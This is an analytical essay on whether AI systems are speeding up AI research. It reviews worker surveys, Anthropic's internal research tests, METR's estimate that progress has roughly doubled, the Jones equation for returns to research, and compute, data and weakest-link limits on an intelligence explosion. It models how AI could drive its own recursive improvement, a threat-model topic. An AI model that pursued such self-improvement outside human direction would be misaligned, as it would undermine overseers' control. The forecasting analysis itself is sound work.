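The evidence on how much AI speeds up individual workers comes mostly from their own estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a Claude model it announced the following month. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. The question covered only projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the low-value extra code. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

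Other results are lower. In METR's own survey, published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues cite this survey and consider Anthropic's fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. They also mention an influential 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues, which found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. Those developers were using the tools of early 2025, before the agents that account for most of the recent change, so the study is more useful as a warning about self-reports than as a guide to current productivity. Anthropic's researchers may report larger gains than other technical workers because they have earlier access to new models or because they are more enthusiastic about their own product, and a survey cannot separate the two explanations.

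Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025 and the fourfold gain by the time models had risen 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even that works out at an average of 9% more research productivity per point, short of the 15% that their model requires for self-sustaining acceleration. But the average covers more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

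As agents do more, people spend more of their time managing them. Business Today reports that at Anthropic, setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A Russian news report on the same internal study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week. Anthropic has also handed some of the checking to Claude. An automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes, and the company calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

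### Tests of AI as a researcher

Controlled tests avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so we shouldn't expect similar gains in real training. But the comparison between models still shows very rapid improvement at one kind of research task.

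That kind of task suits current AI systems unusually well because it has a fixed goal and a computer can score every attempt. They do worse at finding out what has gone wrong. Cunningham and colleagues note that in recent company reports, models generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but had low pass rates on complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

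Anthropic has also tried to test judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

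These percentages come from moments that Anthropic chose because the human had gone astray. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test therefore supports the claim that Claude's judgement is improving, and that a stuck researcher might do well to consult it. It gives no reason to think that research would go better if Claude made all the decisions.

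In a more ambitious experiment, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the 97% score overstates their progress on the underlying problem.

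Producing research that other scientists accept is a harder test. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that AI can complete the whole process at least once, though workshops usually accept weaker papers than the main conference does. Kirgis and colleagues report a less favourable result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), for which they gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they fit the pattern in the companies' own data, in which AI is strongest at carrying out research and weakest at deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is good.

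Anthropic argues that this weakness is not decisive, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, agents could speed up most of the work without having a major idea of their own. The argument is plausible for the steady improvement of existing methods. But it depends on humans choosing directions and judging results fast enough to keep the agents usefully occupied, and the hours that Anthropic's staff already spend on supervision are evidence against that.

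### Whether AI progress has sped up

Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI progress to double. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a fortyfold gain and argues that the estimate is far too high. The author guesses that about a fivefold gain would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, which the author takes as a reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

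Another approach is to check whether the models themselves are improving faster. They are, but the first clear acceleration cannot be due to AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was writing almost none of Anthropic's merged code. Epoch AI associates the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with the methods used to train them. People can evidently speed up AI progress by finding a better method.

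A second acceleration appeared with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its estimated size depends on when the faster growth began. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes two of Anthropic's estimates. If the faster growth began with Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86 times. If it began with Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times, but this estimate depends heavily on a single jump over two months. The online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that few benchmarks were hard enough to test Mythos Preview properly, which made its score less certain, and that Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, not AI. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical and safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

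The most recent estimate comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to unpublished data on training, computing power and model results. According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline already includes most of the 2024 acceleration. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, also with great uncertainty, and it did not find that faster growth in computing power could explain the change.

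METR's estimate is compatible with the system card, although the two appear to conflict. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of double. METR's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier view that doubling the pace would require a 40-fold gain in productivity. In informal Slack polls in October, even the most enthusiastic employees put their own gain at only 12-fold. If they were roughly right, speeding up researchers increases progress more than Anthropic had supposed.

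This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, because METR tried to measure progress itself and had access that other outsiders lack. But readers cannot check the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, as METR acknowledges, took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

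At METR's central estimate, three years of progress would take eighteen months. That is well short of an intelligence explosion, which by definition compresses years of progress into months. Anthropic reached the estimated twofold speedup while its researchers still used its models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

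## Whether better AI researchers outrun diminishing returns

Even if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, the acceleration could stop there. It will continue only if each improvement in the models adds enough research effort to find the next one, even though researchers have already found the easiest ones.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gave an early statement of this problem, asking how much additional intelligence a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its own hardware or algorithms. He called this gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The critical number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's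 reactor ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons were released with a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for machine intelligence. In a "fizzle", most problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step, so reinvestment soon brings almost nothing. In a "combustion", AI grows like the world economy, which has expanded roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested their discoveries. In an "explosion", returns are far higher because an AI can rebuild the mind that makes the discoveries, which no human inventor could do. As evidence for an explosion, he cited human evolution, which produced large gains in intelligence without exponentially more selection. He did not estimate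 the returns in these arguments, but he asked each side to state its view as a curve that past observations could contradict. Economists have since come closer to doing this, using an equation they already applied to technological progress overall.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe progress in a whole economy. In Ord's notation it is:

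Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and *Ȧ* is the rate at which it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. But people who work at the same time duplicate some work and have to coordinate, so λ should be below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

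The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate and makes the effect easier to see:

Ȧ / A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve halves every time *A* rises fourfold, so the team has to keep growing to maintain the pace. In Jones's account of economic history, the number of people finding ideas did keep growing, because better technology supported a larger population.

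AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. A new algorithm that halves the computation each AI researcher needs will double the number of researchers the chips can run. *L* is then proportional to *A*, or *L* = *C* · *A*, where *C* is the computing power available for running researchers. The growth rate becomes:

Ȧ / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

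If λ is larger than β, so that λ/β exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises and progress accelerates. If λ equals β, growth stays exponential, and if β is larger, growth slows.

This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. In the long run, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of research effort. At *r* = 1.5, a doubled workforce eventually multiplies efficiency by 2.8, which enlarges the workforce by the same factor, so each round is bigger than the last. At *r* = 0.8, a doubled workforce multiplies efficiency by only 1.7, and the rounds shrink. Ord uses *r* for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β of *A* in the formula for *Ȧ* once AI does the research. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere their values differ, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one each paper uses.

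### Two worked cases

If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then *r* is 1.5 (and Ord's exponent is 1.25), and the growth rate rises as *A*^0.25. If efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research, it will be about 3.6 times its starting level after one year, 24 times after two and 1,040 times after three. It reaches 10,000 times the starting level after about 3.3 years, whereas a steady tripling would have taken 8.4 years. Progress is by then ten times as fast as at the start, because 10,000^0.25 is 10. In roughly the last three months, efficiency rises almost tenfold, which is about two years' progress at the original pace.

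If λ drops to 0.4 while β stays at 0.5, *r* is 0.8 and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−0.1). It falls to about 79% of its starting value after a tenfold gain in efficiency and to 40% after a 10,000-fold gain, which takes nearly 14 years. AI does all the research and keeps improving itself throughout, but more and more slowly.

In both cases progress starts at its old pace when AI takes over, which may be too slow because the workforce could grow enormously at the same moment. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. A model produces around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, while the leading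 companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert research skills would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

A jump of that size would matter even if *r* were below 1. With *r* at 0.8 and λ at 0.4, a workforce that suddenly became a thousand times larger would at first work about 16 times as fast. Growth would then slow, as in the second case, but the first year would still bring about nine years' worth of progress, which is an intelligence explosion by the ordinary definition. Ho and Whitfill (2025) likewise note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that *r* mainly governs the long run and that the short run may be more complicated.

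The nine years come from an equation in which researchers are the only input. If researchers accounted for a third of the research effort and experimental compute for the rest, the same thousandfold increase would speed up progress only 2.5 times. The change would also be less sudden if AI took over research tasks gradually, as it seems to be doing.

### What the history of technology implies for *r*

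Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed more and more research effort to sustain steady growth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ege Erdil and co-authors (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reached a similar result for software and AI algorithms, where past discoveries alone would not keep progress accelerating. These findings mean that β is above zero in Jones's equation, but they do not show that *r* is below 1.

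In chip-making, returns stayed far above the threshold even though ideas became much harder to find. Research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed about 18 times the effort to maintain its pace, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled every two years or so, which makes about 21 doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which puts *r* at about 5.

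There was no explosion in chip-making because better chips did not automatically increase the number of chip designers. The semiconductor figure is also not a fair guide to AI software because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's team measured effort by research spending, which includes equipment as well as people, whereas only the labour would grow in a software-driven explosion. The figure still counters the simplest argument from diminishing returns, that the rising difficulty of research is enough to rule out acceleration.

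### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three branches of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting each field's papers in the academic database OpenAlex, and compared it with existing estimates of how fast algorithms had improved. Their central values for *r*, as Chan and colleagues report them, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The language-model estimate is the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include the threshold.

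Even those wide intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of algorithmic progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was constant. The number of papers is also a crude measure of research effort, because fields borrow from one another. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work, but adding all vision papers would include many that never helped language models.

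Their second method uses data from OpenAI since late 2022 instead of counting papers. If progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, based on estimates of its share of research spending. Algorithmic efficiency rose about threefold a year. On the logarithmic scale that the formula uses, efficiency grew at 1.1 and inputs at about 1.15, which gives an *r* of roughly 0.96.

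The same writers' estimates of *r* range from just under 1 to almost 2, depending on what they count as research effort. The OpenAI figure leaves out academics, whose work the company also uses, and this omission probably biases the estimate downward. Academics' numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise *r*.

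A more serious correction lowers the estimates of *r*. The historical figures come from a period when researchers had more chips to experiment on every year, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may be due to the chips. If the number of AI researchers keeps growing but the number of chips does not, only the labour part of the input grows. Under a standard assumption about how labour and chips combine, Ho and Whitfill find that *r* should be cut to a third of its estimated value, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Whether that assumption suits AI research is a separate dispute about experimental compute, but the correction is larger than most of the differences between the estimates.

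Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), also holds computing power constant and makes research labour proportional to the level of the software, but it handles uncertainty differently. It runs the model many times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The distribution within each range is log-uniform, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. This is more informative than a single best guess because it shows how often the assumptions lead to fast growth. But the results depend on the ranges chosen, and the historical data do little to narrow them.

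### The tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months.

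The 17-month result requires an *r* above 1, but it also depends on the difference between λ and β, which determines how quickly growth accelerates. The historical data give a much more precise estimate of their ratio than of either number alone. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic, because they mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. They hope the ratio is still usable, but the ratio alone is not enough to calculate the 17 months.

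If *r* stays at about 1.4 and λ falls to 1, the calculation gives 23 months. With λ at 0.5, it gives more than three and a half years, and efficiency would have to rise more than ten-millionfold in that time. That might be more than software allows, since Forethought estimates that the total room for improvement after full automation is between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold. The year and a half is therefore best read as one of several results that the same evidence permits, and towards the fast end.

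### Where the equation may not fit

A larger problem is what *A* measures. Better algorithms translate most simply into more researchers when they improve inference efficiency, the computation needed to run a model of a given ability. If that computation halves, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The estimates of *r*, however, use training efficiency, the computation needed to create such a model. Progress in training gives a company more capable systems rather than more systems, so using the same formula requires assuming that capability adds to research in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both kinds of efficiency.

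The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, smarter models would add more to research than the formula allows, and *r* would in effect be higher. But intelligence has plausibly risen much more slowly than efficiency, so *r* would be lower if output were measured in intelligence.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation would hold during an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the researchers many times over within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so an infinite number would make infinite progress immediately. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend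 on earlier ones. The equation may therefore greatly overstate how much progress a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would produce. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of the software limits what extra effort can achieve, which is more realistic but harder to estimate.

METR has gathered some direct evidence about how quickly AI researchers run out of ideas. It asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues write that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but then hit diminishing returns much faster than people do. The agents' progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

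The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single problem, and METR tested the agents that existed in mid-2026. Better agents might get further before levelling off. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agent-hours as researcher-hours, as the estimate of 20 million researchers does. If the ten-thousandth copy of an agent finds only what the first hundred have already found, λ is much lower for AI labour than for human labour.

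### How strong the loop is today

All these estimates of *r* concern a future in which AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the present loop, with humans still in it, is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They break the loop into three steps and multiply the elasticities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

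The return to research is the same quantity as *r*. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year and the inputs to research have been growing at very roughly the same rate.

For the last step, they use the relationship between training computation and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in computation. They get an elasticity of about 6.5 after converting the index to an exponential scale, which means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the original index by about 0.065 points.

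Hardly any evidence exists for the middle step, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to just sustain itself. Each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by about 15%. A 1% gain in efficiency would then add 0.065 points, which would increase research effort by 1%, and with returns of 1 that effort would raise efficiency by another 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

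The best available comparison is an average gain of about 9% a point, implied by the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to only 0.56% more research effort, so the loop fades. Staff would have needed to become almost 12 times as productive over the 16 points that this average covers to meet the threshold.

The 9% estimate is below the 15% threshold, but either number could easily change. The threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and Cunningham and colleagues list several disputed estimates of that rate. If efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to 18%. If it has grown tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026 for all stages of training together, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

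The 9% is also uncertain, and more likely too high than too low. Even if the fourfold gain were real, it would measure only the increase in staff output, which is one part of research effort. If staff account for a third of that effort and experimental compute for the rest, quadrupling staff output multiplies total effort by about 1.6, or 3% per point. However, the gain per point may be rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

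The evidence suggests that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one survey of 130 people, an index that combines benchmarks, and a growth rate that researchers estimate at anywhere from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year.

### Why the two results are compatible

The value *r* must exceed for progress to sustain its own acceleration falls as AI does more of the research. The threshold is 1 after full automation, when a 1% gain in efficiency brings 1% more research labour. While people still do much of the work, the same gain brings less extra labour. On the 9% estimate it brings 0.56%, which raises the threshold to about 1.8. Most of Ho and Whitfill's central range lies between these two thresholds. With an *r* of 1.4, for example, the loop would be too weak today but strong enough after full automation, even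 if ideas were just as hard to find.

Automation thus affects the outcome twice, by adding researchers and by lowering the return that each doubling of effort must bring. This is a reason to expect the loop to strengthen as AI takes over more tasks, so today's weak loop is poor evidence that an explosion will never happen. But the loop could strengthen without producing an explosion. If *r* is exactly 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, even full automation would leave growth exponential, and the growth rate would not rise. A slightly lower *r* would make progress fade, and correcting for a fixed stock of chips would lower *r* considerably.

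AI companies could narrow these ranges with information they already hold. No public data show what share of research spending goes to running AI researchers, and the shares for staff and experiments are rough estimates. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with only their researchers doubled, only their chips doubled, and both doubled.

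## Computing power, data and tasks that resist automation

An explosion driven by software alone has to happen on roughly the chips developers already own. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* all fall below 1 once the supply of chips stops growing, but this result depends on an assumption about how well extra researchers can substitute for chips. Training data could also run short, and AI may remain unable to do some research tasks.

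### Experimental compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If millions of AI systems doing research had to share that computing power, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

How much this would slow them depends on whether chips and researchers are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if good thinking can replace experiments, for example by letting researchers discard bad ideas before trying them. They are complements if even the best researcher needs a large experiment to find out whether an idea works. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra chips.

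In the standard formula, total research effort *F* is:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, both relative to their starting levels, and γ (gamma) is the share of research effort that computing power supplies at the start. When σ is below 1, *F* has a ceiling that no number of researchers can lift. If γ is two-thirds, the weight Ho and Whitfill gave to computing power at OpenAI, the ceilings are:

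| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Largest possible gain in research effort on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) use this formula in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to work out when progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, *r* has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1, which matches Ho and Whitfill's division by three. If σ is below 1, acceleration lasts only if each discovery makes the next one easier. If discoveries did get easier in this way, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

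A σ below 1 would therefore almost certainly rule out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, but years of progress could still happen within months. The ceiling is high enough for a large, temporary speed-up at a σ of 0.9, but not at 0.5.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff numbers, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so they could measure how strongly companies responded. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing power per employee. This gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

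The second calculation assumes that a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments of a certain size. If its largest training run becomes ten times bigger and its experiments have to grow in proportion, the same chips can run only 100. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power was getting cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if researchers could not do without these experiments. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so computing power would be an almost complete bottleneck.

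Neither estimate is solid. The first drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices differently. They call the result qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means complements rather than substitutes. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but this is partly a result of how the data were constructed. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, so the data cannot show companies cutting back as experiments became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed much over time. The ratio is also far from Epoch AI's 90% for the same company and year, although the two may define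 research differently.

Which calculation applies depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that further research could improve this. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off improvement would not remove the bottleneck. If researchers could learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many, and progress would then hit the same limit at a higher level. To escape it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

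### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some evidence suggests that small experiments can mislead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Together, the improvements made training only about eight times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given nearly 22 times, so their effects partly overlapped.

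Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The largest is the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. This share is uncertain because their largest models had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one when the curve is extended to the scale of 2023.

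If this is right, some of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from developers using the same discovery on more and more chips. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this can distort the measurements. A series of ever-larger models of one modern design appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with the LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A software-driven explosion would lose this source of progress, because the number of chips would not be growing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the implied training efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If the lower rate applies when the number of chips is fixed, their value for *r* falls from about 1 to about 0.4.

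Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is wrong, but offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of them. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they had, as university laboratories already do, though nobody knows how much developers would find.

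A fixed supply of chips can also be large. A company with today's largest data centres would get the full benefit of a discovery as important as the Transformer at once, without buying more chips. But the switch to the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains, so discoveries on that scale are rare. They are also hard to recognise in small tests, so a shortage of experimental compute could delay the discoveries that matter most.

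### Data

AI systems could also run out of material to learn from. Chan and colleagues write that from 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write extra examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

The shortage would matter more if data have driven most of the progress so far. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that they have. He compares Llama 2, a model from 2023, with the much stronger Qwen3 from 2025. The two have nearly the same design, but Qwen3's developers trained it on far more material written or selected to teach skills such as mathematics and programming. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and worked answers, and Millidge put the revenue of two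 leading suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around a billion dollars each. He says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, since the term covers gains from better data.

Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains came from. Patel and Han (2026) did something close to this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

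These figures may not apply to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its data carefully, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Patel and Han also point out that many design improvements made large training runs possible, a benefit their test could not detect. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the gains will continue. Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting within a fixed archive are limited.

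One reply is that AI could select the data. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, observed that many past improvements are of a kind that automated researchers could find by choosing different data, training a model and seeing whether it does better. This would speed up progress but would not enlarge the archive.

AI systems can also produce their own training data, as they already do in post-training when a computer marks their attempts at a task. The supply of such data depends on computing power and a stock of suitable problems, which AI systems could help write. Cunningham and colleagues think this data may be easier to increase than web text, where better filtering looks like a one-time gain. But Millidge argues that if experts have to build a practice environment for every skill, the systems still lack the general ability to learn that human-level AI would need,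 and that covering all human work this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

Both views may be right about different kinds of work. AI research suits the method well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result within hours. In biology, the answer may come from a slow and costly laboratory experiment. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop AI from improving at AI research than at other kinds of work.

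### The weakest link

Even with enough chips and data, a few tasks that AI cannot do could hold back all the others. Suppose that training a model involves two computing processes, and AI can improve only the second. If their efficiencies are *A*₁ and *A*₂, their costs are 1/*A*₁ and 1/*A*₂, and the overall efficiency *A* follows from adding the costs:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both efficiencies start at 1, the total cost is 2 and *A* is 0.5. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 1.1, so *A* rises to 0.91, or 1.8 times its starting value. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises *A* to 1.98 times its starting value. Even if the second process cost nothing, the first would still cost 1, so improving the second alone can at most double *A*.

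The feedback loop weakens as the second process improves. At the start, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% adds only 0.09%. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Spurts can also end because an algorithm is close to its own limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

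Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others. They expect it to help most where checking a result takes little computing power, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of computing power to test. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a new network design was by far the most valuable advance of the past decade, AI may be least useful for the kind of work that has mattered most.

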